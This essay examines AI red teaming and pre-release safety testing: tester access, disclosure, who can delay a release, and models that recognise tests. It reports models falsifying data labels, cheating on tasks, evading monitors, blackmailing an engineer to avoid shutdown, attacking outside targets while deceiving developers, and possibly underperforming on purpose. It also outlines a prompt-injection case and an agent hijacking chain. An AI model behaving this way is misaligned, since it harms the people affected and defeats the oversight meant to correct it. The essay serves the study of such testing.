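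The second pattern is minimum compliance, which Ren and colleagues call "mediocracy". Testers of a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. A chatbot could pass that test and still give harmful advice in ordinary words. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry. She thought regulators would go after the worst offender, and the safest company would have to give its customers a worse product.

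The third pattern is inertia. Testers who worked closely with a model's developers knew how it was trained and tended to attack it in predictable ways. One participant recalled a manager telling testers to use their imagination instead of methods documented online, because engineers would already have fixed the weaknesses those methods exploited. This advice leaves more time for finding new attacks, but if every tester follows it, nobody checks whether the old fixes work, and people mistake a lesson that was only observed for one that was learned.

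Many of the red teamers also had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern can report a flaw but is unlikely to persuade a product director to delay a release.

These interviews cannot show how common such pressure is. The sample is small, more than half of the participants had less than a year of red teaming experience, and the managers they criticized did not give their side. Chinese companies also have to satisfy content rules that American ones do not, which may explain some of the work with word lists. But several people in different jobs described the same kind of pressure, and testing a product just before its release date could plausibly cause it.

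One participant described a better arrangement. His team was testing a therapy chatbot, and when a test user showed signs of distress, the team offered to meet the person and arranged for a counselor to follow up. The testers had counselors to contact because the company already worked with counseling institutions.

### What cyber red teams agree on first

Cybersecurity red teams, which attack computer systems with the owner's permission, have faced this problem for decades. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compared them with AI red teams in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* and argued that the two fields should merge.

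Before a cyber red team starts, it agrees on rules of engagement with the host, the organization it will attack. The rules define what the testers may attack, which risks matter most, when each side must report or publish a flaw, and what legal protection the testers have. After the attack, the testers must demonstrate each flaw and explain fairly how serious it is, and the host must work with them on a repair. These duties cover much of what is needed to turn a finding into a change, although the host still has to fund it.

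AI red teams often lack such an agreement. Sinha and colleagues used a review of published research in which the 99 papers on AI red teaming did not report a planning stage with the host before the attack, while the literature on cyber red teams did. Published papers may not reflect what companies do in private, and some describe academic experiments that had no host. But critics of AI red teaming have also complained about unclear reporting procedures and a lack of trust between hosts and testers.

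AI companies and outside researchers both contribute to the problem. Leading companies' usage policies often don't protect outsiders who look for flaws in good faith, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to breaking the rules. Researchers also often skip the standard steps for disclosing a flaw responsibly.

In cybersecurity, coordinated vulnerability disclosure means that the person who finds a flaw tells the affected company privately, agrees with it on how long the repair should take, and publishes the flaw afterward so that others can check their own products. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which this worked for only one company. Outside researchers found a way to make a model reveal parts of its training data and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

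OpenAI had fixed its own product and had no duty to check Google's. Some experts want a dedicated center to coordinate reports of AI flaws, with separate reward programs for the people who find them. Sinha and colleagues would rather extend the existing cybersecurity system, because attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. Either arrangement would give outsiders somewhere to send a report and help warn other companies, but would not by itself force a company to fix the flaw.

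### Why nobody has counted the repairs

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of reported AI flaws that developers fix. Auditors could count the completed repairs after the Cyber Storm exercise because DHS had written a list of repairs. AI developers do not publish comparable lists, and outsiders send their reports to many companies.

Such a count would also be harder to interpret. Programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have spent more than a decade studying images altered to fool image-recognition systems, with little progress toward a fix. A developer may be able to block the attack described in a report while leaving the model open to similar ones.

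Sinha and colleagues recommend recording a general weakness separately from each specific attack that exploits it. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report that it had fixed every flaw on its list even though the underlying weakness remained. Separate records could give the developer credit for blocking an attack while still letting the public see that the weakness had not been fixed.

### A flaw with two owners

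Responsibility for acting on a finding is harder to assign when one company builds a product on another company's model. In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an outside developer's model for its customer service assistant. When a researcher uploads a document containing hidden instructions, the assistant follows them and reveals part of another customer's record.

The model's developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, but cannot guarantee that it always will. The bank can make a more dependable fix, which only it can make, by stopping the assistant from opening any record that does not belong to the logged-in customer. That would limit the damage even if the model followed the instructions. But the bank cannot protect the other businesses that use the same model. For that, the developer has to improve the model or at least warn its customers.

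If the researcher tells only the bank, the other businesses that use the model remain exposed. If the researcher tells only the developer, the bank may leave its records open while it waits for a better model. If the researcher tells both, each can reasonably believe that the other is responsible. After Exercise Cygnus, the British health department was responsible for work on care homes it did not run, but here each company can at least make its own repair. A contract could assign the two repairs separately, set a deadline for each, and require a joint retest of the finished product.

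Acting on testers' findings is harder when anyone can download the model. The developer cannot repair a flaw in copies that other people already have. Every business that runs a copy, including small firms that may never hear about the flaw, then has to protect its own product.

### Who can delay a release

At a large developer, it is clearer who can delay a release, at least on paper. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But a board committee is far removed from routine updates, so it is unlikely to offer much protection when testers can describe a problem in one only as a feeling.

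In its account of the GPT-4o decision, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch. Georgetown Law asked who had authorized the release and what the approval process was. The answers matter because testers with a vague worry need to know whom to convince. OpenAI later promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, which at least requires someone to make that decision.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In October 2026 he explained his resignation in The Atlantic, writing that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he believes is necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*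 (2026).

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him saying the company "has thrived by trial and error". He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had canceled the release of Astra five days before Robinson's essay appeared, which gave the reply some support. But canceling one launch does not show that the company wasn't rushing others, and Robinson had seen many launches from inside the company.

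The GPT-4o update supports both sides. Trial and error exposed the problem within two days, after OpenAI's own checks had missed it, and the company reversed the update at once. OpenAI argued that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems that its tests miss. But trial and error is much less attractive when the failure can't be reversed, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

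Besides careful testing, Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also involves who can order a shutdown. In the American nuclear program, that power does not belong to the company that would lose money from closing the plant. OpenAI, by contrast, made the decisions on both GPT-4o and Astra itself.

### What a bad result costs

A developer that publishes a bad result gives critics and competitors something to use against it, so even a company with a sincere safety policy may keep quiet. In their review of earlier research, Ren and colleagues noted that reputational risk is a strong reason not to disclose what a red team found.

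OpenAI's candid account of the GPT-4o update won praise but was also used as evidence against the company. Willison, who had called the company's first, shorter explanation "relatively thin", was delighted with the longer one and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure. In a brief written partly for law enforcement officials, Georgetown Law quoted OpenAI's admission that it had not tested for sycophancy before launch, and asked what the company's internal documents showed about its knowledge of the risk. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that the shorter explanation had been safer.

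But users had already seen the behavior by then, so OpenAI had little to hide. A developer can stay silent much more easily about a problem that appears only in internal tests. Japan's nuclear regulators were in a similar position until the Fukushima accident exposed the gaps in their plans.

The Astra decision was embarrassing for OpenAI, which had to admit publicly that internal testing had found its newest model less honest than the one before. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported the news alongside warnings from industry leaders about increasingly powerful AI. But OpenAI could also present the decision as restraint, and no customer was using the model.

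Developers find it harder to publish a bad result about a model they are about to sell, because they also have to explain why they are releasing it anyway. They are therefore most tempted to soften findings in system cards, although neither the GPT-4o case nor Robinson's criticism, as Reuters and Bloomberg reported it, shows OpenAI doing so. Developers would have less to fear if all of them had to publish the same kinds of results. Japan's nuclear regulator, for example, now grades every plant operator's drills, so operators do not choose whether to risk the embarrassment of a poor grade.

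### Flaws that OpenAI fixed quickly

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer and use websites for its user. At first the flaws looked useless because other protections blocked them. The testers then combined them with a trick that made the AI model follow an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day after the testers reported them.

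This supports Sinha and colleagues' argument for testing the model and the surrounding software together, since neither half of the attack would have been enough alone. It also shows that a precise finding is much easier to act on. The government testers could demonstrate the attack and measure how often it succeeded, whereas the people who tried GPT-4o could say only that something felt wrong. The government testers also had an established contact at OpenAI, so their report reached people who could change the product.

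Britain's AI Security Institute, another government body, had a similar arrangement with OpenAI in 2025. It tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the company's models to develop biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed the product and further trained the systems that watch for misuse, and the testers attacked the safeguards again. Repeated testing let both sides check whether a repair had worked, which a single report before launch cannot do.

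OpenAI had good reasons of its own to act on these reports. A hijacked agent would have harmed paying customers, and the company controlled the software and could fix the flaws without taking the product off the market. Unlike with GPT-4o, it did not have to choose between the testers' findings and a popular feature. Astra's faults were in the model's own behavior, and in that case OpenAI gave up the release and turned to making later models safer.

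## AI safety testing: set conditions and routine passes

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was able to attack OpenAI's safeguards again after the company repaired them. Outside testers often have much less access. They may get a new model for a few days before its release, on terms the developer sets. Developers have given this early access voluntarily, according to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception.

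The controllers of Millennium Challenge decided in advance which side would win. AI developers do not appear to fix the results of safety tests in this way, but a good result shows little about the model if testers have too little time or access.

### How long testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gathers published figures up to April 2026. Its compiler used an AI model for the research and only spot-checked the results. Many developers don't disclose how long their testing took, so the figures may not be typical. The table shows some of the recent figures and adds GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what models can do without human help, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

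| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
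| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. The testing of GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received a first version of the model four weeks (20 business days) before the release and worked on it for three weeks.

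A short test is most likely to miss rare behavior. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra did simulated research on the welfare of AI models and falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run the newer model only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983^100). OpenAI let Apollo run the model many times in a few days, which partly made up for the short schedule.

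Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. More computing power does not help when testers still have to design the test. By declining, Apollo at least avoided having a hurried test counted as a pass.

### What testers can see and publish

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved during training), and Apollo tested a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra. Early testing is useful because developers can still fix what the testers find. But later training can change a model's behavior, so somebody has to repeat the important tests on the version that users will get. METR (2026) had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

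Testers also learn much more if they can read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. When METR tested GPT-5 with this access, it found many cases of cheating and concluded that the model was probably not failing on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days but could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it could not compare how often the two models suspected they were being tested.

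A developer may also control what testers publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The same approval rule had applied to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November.

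Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company that shows outsiders an unreleased model is sharing trade secrets and perhaps a dangerous tool. METR (2026) limits information about such models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. Theft is also a risk. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, though the key worked only for public models.

But a company can protect its secrets by removing technical details, without a veto over conclusions. Even if OpenAI never uses its veto, readers cannot know whether a more critical report exists. METR's finances make it somewhat more independent. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to, and free use of, their models.

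Testers have had more freedom over scenarios. UK AISI designed a new test for GPT-6 Astra after models had attacked real open-source software projects. The test simulated the internet, so the model could not harm anyone. The model could choose its own moves, unlike the enemy in Millennium Challenge, and UK AISI found a serious fault.

Anthropic gave METR, an outside research group, an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work (METR, 2026). METR published reviews of two versions of the report and described how the reviews differed. Its staff also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI that autumn. Both exercises exposed new weaknesses, and neither had to fit into the last days before a launch.

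### When a result crosses a line

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026.

The result still led to many changes. The framework required OpenAI to have safeguards even for internal use of such a model. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. Monitors checked everything the model did with tools and alerted staff who could stop the work. Before employees could use a version, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. At first, only some employees could use it. OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new rules. When it released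 the model, it extended the monitoring to outside users, which took considerable computing power.

Although the release went ahead, this was not a ritual test. The framework is meant to match dangerous abilities with safeguards, and OpenAI added many. The weakness is that OpenAI, unlike the owner of an American nuclear plant, also judged whether those safeguards were sufficient.

In April 2026, Anthropic instead withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large increase in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A company can therefore act on a worrying capability without canceling the model or selling it to everyone.

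Later in the year, Anthropic raised a risk rating without withholding the models concerned, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In their system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low rather than very low", explaining that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a worse rating, but a rating can limit a company only if the company has said beforehand which rating would stop a release.

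GPT-6 Astra also did worse than its predecessor on a test OpenAI considers important. When it misbehaved, its chain of thought contained less evidence of the misbehavior, which made it harder for monitors to detect. When OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway because it respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the alignment tests.

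That argument is partly circular. In the largest of those tests, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and had a monitor look for misbehavior, partly by reading the model's reasoning. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the newer model's reasoning reveals less, some of the improvement may come from worse detection. Worse detection probably doesn't explain all of it, because other tests that looked at the model's actions also showed large improvements.

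### Why companies rewrite their rules

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped this unconditional promise and relied more on regular public reports about risk. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold.

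METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol supports the second argument. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in this way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

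- If the cheating attempts counted as failures, the horizon was about 11 hours.
- If METR discarded them, it was about 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had supplied, that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but a company cannot easily make a halt depend on such an uncertain number.

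Critics accept that the measurements are poor but draw a different conclusion. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow in small steps, none of which would set off an alarm. An imprecise test can also be a reason to stop earlier, just as engineers leave a safety margin. Anthropic's argument about competitors is harder to answer, since one company cannot make the others wait, but it is an argument for a rule that binds them all. The public has little reason to count on a developer's rule if the developer can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome.

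### Tests that no model fails

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that companies should handle a red team's findings much as the exercise manuals prescribe, from tracking them to checking the repairs. Otherwise, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise", though they do not expect a company to fix everything. They do not count how many companies skip these steps. The fire drills on the *Bonhomme Richard* were much the same as the exercises they criticize, since failing scores led to no extra practice.

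Majumdar and colleagues also object that AI companies mostly test things they have already built. A red team could ask much earlier whether a product needs AI at all, or what the system must never do, because the company has usually settled those questions by the week before launch.

Some tests in system cards are a milder kind of ritual because nearly every model passes them. On HealthBench Consensus, a test of answers to health questions, the five models that OpenAI compared in the GPT-6 Astra card all scored between 95.1 and 95.6. A difference that small is unlikely to affect a release. OpenAI wrote that the wider HealthBench test was reaching the limit of what it could measure and that the company reported every version for completeness.

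An easy test can still be useful. If a new model suddenly scored 80, OpenAI would know that something had gone wrong in training. The company also reruns old jailbreaks, prompts that once got past a model's refusals, to check that earlier fixes still work. The *Bonhomme Richard*'s drills could have served the same purpose if somebody had responded to the red marks.

OpenAI retires some tests when they become too easy. It dropped two tests of prompt injection, an attack in which outside text contains instructions meant to hijack the model, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. It also built a harder set of safety tests from real conversations that its models had handled badly. Its models still do not pass every test easily. In a new test of whether models work around warnings and access barriers, GPT-6 Astra did so 19 percent of the time, though this was much better than GPT-5.6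 Sol's 64 percent.

Developers also rely on the results of earlier models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic noted that it had judged a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Unlike the *Bonhomme Richard*'s fire safety council, which postponed a drill because of past scores, Anthropic did test the new model. But the comparison with Fable 5 is only as reliable as the original judgment of that model, and within months Anthropic was describing this kind of risk as low rather than very low.

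### Models that recognize a test

Advance notice does little harm to a test of a county's sirens, but it can spoil a test of how people behave when nobody is watching. Many AI safety evaluations are meant to show how a model behaves when it is not being watched, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

Apollo found that in 41 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure rose to 51 percent when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence in either direction.

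Counting the remarks models make about being tested probably understates how often they recognize a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognized tests at a significant rate and did not always say so. Testers can catch a model that writes "this looks like a test", but they have much more trouble catching one that notices without saying so. UK AISI has begun to examine this ability separately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company, and whether they could tell a test from real use.

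A model may recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting a test 9.6 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. Suspicions that the models did not voice could still have had an effect.

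Earlier OpenAI models seriously misbehaved in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, which involved very hard hacking problems. The company then built a test with similar problems and planted a honeypot, an easier target that the model was not supposed to attack. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent.

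UK AISI also gave GPT-6 Astra hard hacking problems, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

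The two results are compatible, since a model can leave one planted target alone and attack another. But anyone who read only the launch announcement would have gotten too favorable an impression. OpenAI published UK AISI's findings in the system card, and six days after the launch it added a clearer warning to the card that a model with no observed failures in a test may still be unreliable elsewhere.

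UK AISI's result is also uncertain, for the opposite reason. GPT-6 Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it recognised that the targets were not real, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they should not have done.

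A model might also do badly on purpose. A fire crew rarely wants to fail a drill, so its performance is a fair guide to its ability. An AI model that expects developers to restrict it if it seems dangerous could have a reason to hide an ability. GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without the monitors catching it when OpenAI instructed it to do so. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade detection, so it shows that the model can do this, but not that it does so unprompted.

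For the same reason, METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating. If OpenAI could catch and report this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR wrote that it might become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Good results are therefore harder to interpret for a model than for a ship's crew. A crew that stops failing its fire drills has most likely improved, though the fire on the *Bonhomme Richard* shows why an inspector should still check.

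The Navy responded to rehearsed drills with surprise inspections. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is to replay real tasks, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The company showed another model pairs of records, each containing an original task and a replay by GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to pick the original. It wrongly picked the replay 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Such replays are more convincing than most invented scenarios, but they cover only situations that have already come up.

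### Repairs that hold only on the test

Greater Manchester Police could have reduced its duty officer's workload by giving some of the phone calls to a colleague. The effect of this change would have been easy to predict, and the change would have helped in a bombing as well as a shooting. AI developers often have no fix that is as predictable or as widely useful. They can train a model until it stops misbehaving in a test without knowing whether its behaviour has changed much outside that test.

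*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. In 2025 the company found that its Claude 4 models, like those of other developers, sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Other scenarios tempted the model to sabotage a competitor's research or frame somebody for a crime.

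The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the original tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted the temptation. The rate of misbehavior on the original tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. They then rewrote the training examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, and the rate dropped to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much training text, it fell to about 1 percent.

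Judged only by the test score, this kind of training succeeded, but it did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without removing most of it. In exercise terms, the developer has observed a lesson and passed a retest, but the retest is too similar to the training. Human crews can have this problem too. On the *Bonhomme Richard*, the teams drilled only in sleeping areas. The Navy could solve this by drilling in other parts of the ship, but nobody can list all the situations in which a general-purpose AI model might go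 wrong.

Training on narrow cases is sometimes enough. If a particular trick gets past a model's refusals, Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train against that trick. They objected to training against blackmail in this way because they saw it as a symptom of a broader problem. Claude 4's safety training was almost entirely ordinary conversations, and the model had not learned how to behave when it could act on its own. They suspect that it fell back on ideas from science fiction about how AIs behave.

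### Training that carried over

The same team found methods that worked beyond the test. The most efficient one used training examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical problem, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material reduced misbehavior on the blackmail and sabotage tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself faced similar dilemmas. The resulting model also did best of those compared on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment audit.

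The quality of the advice strongly affected the misbehavior rate. A Claude model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet this training cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In separate experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through later training. A third, simpler method was to add descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises, even though the model did not need the tools. This produced a small but significant improvement on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

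In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

These results come largely from Anthropic's own researchers, tests and models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the company's small and medium-sized models, and they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. They do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and they cannot rule out harmful behavior in untested situations. "Carried over" therefore means that the improvement also appeared in audits unlike the training examples, which is still much better evidence than a high score on familiar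 cases.

Anthropic now looks for the cause of a fault, tries several repairs, and judges them on a test that it has kept out of training. This resembles the invented county's second flood exercise, which used different crews. Unlike the county, however, a developer that trains on a test makes it much less useful as a check, so someone has to build a new one that the model has not seen.
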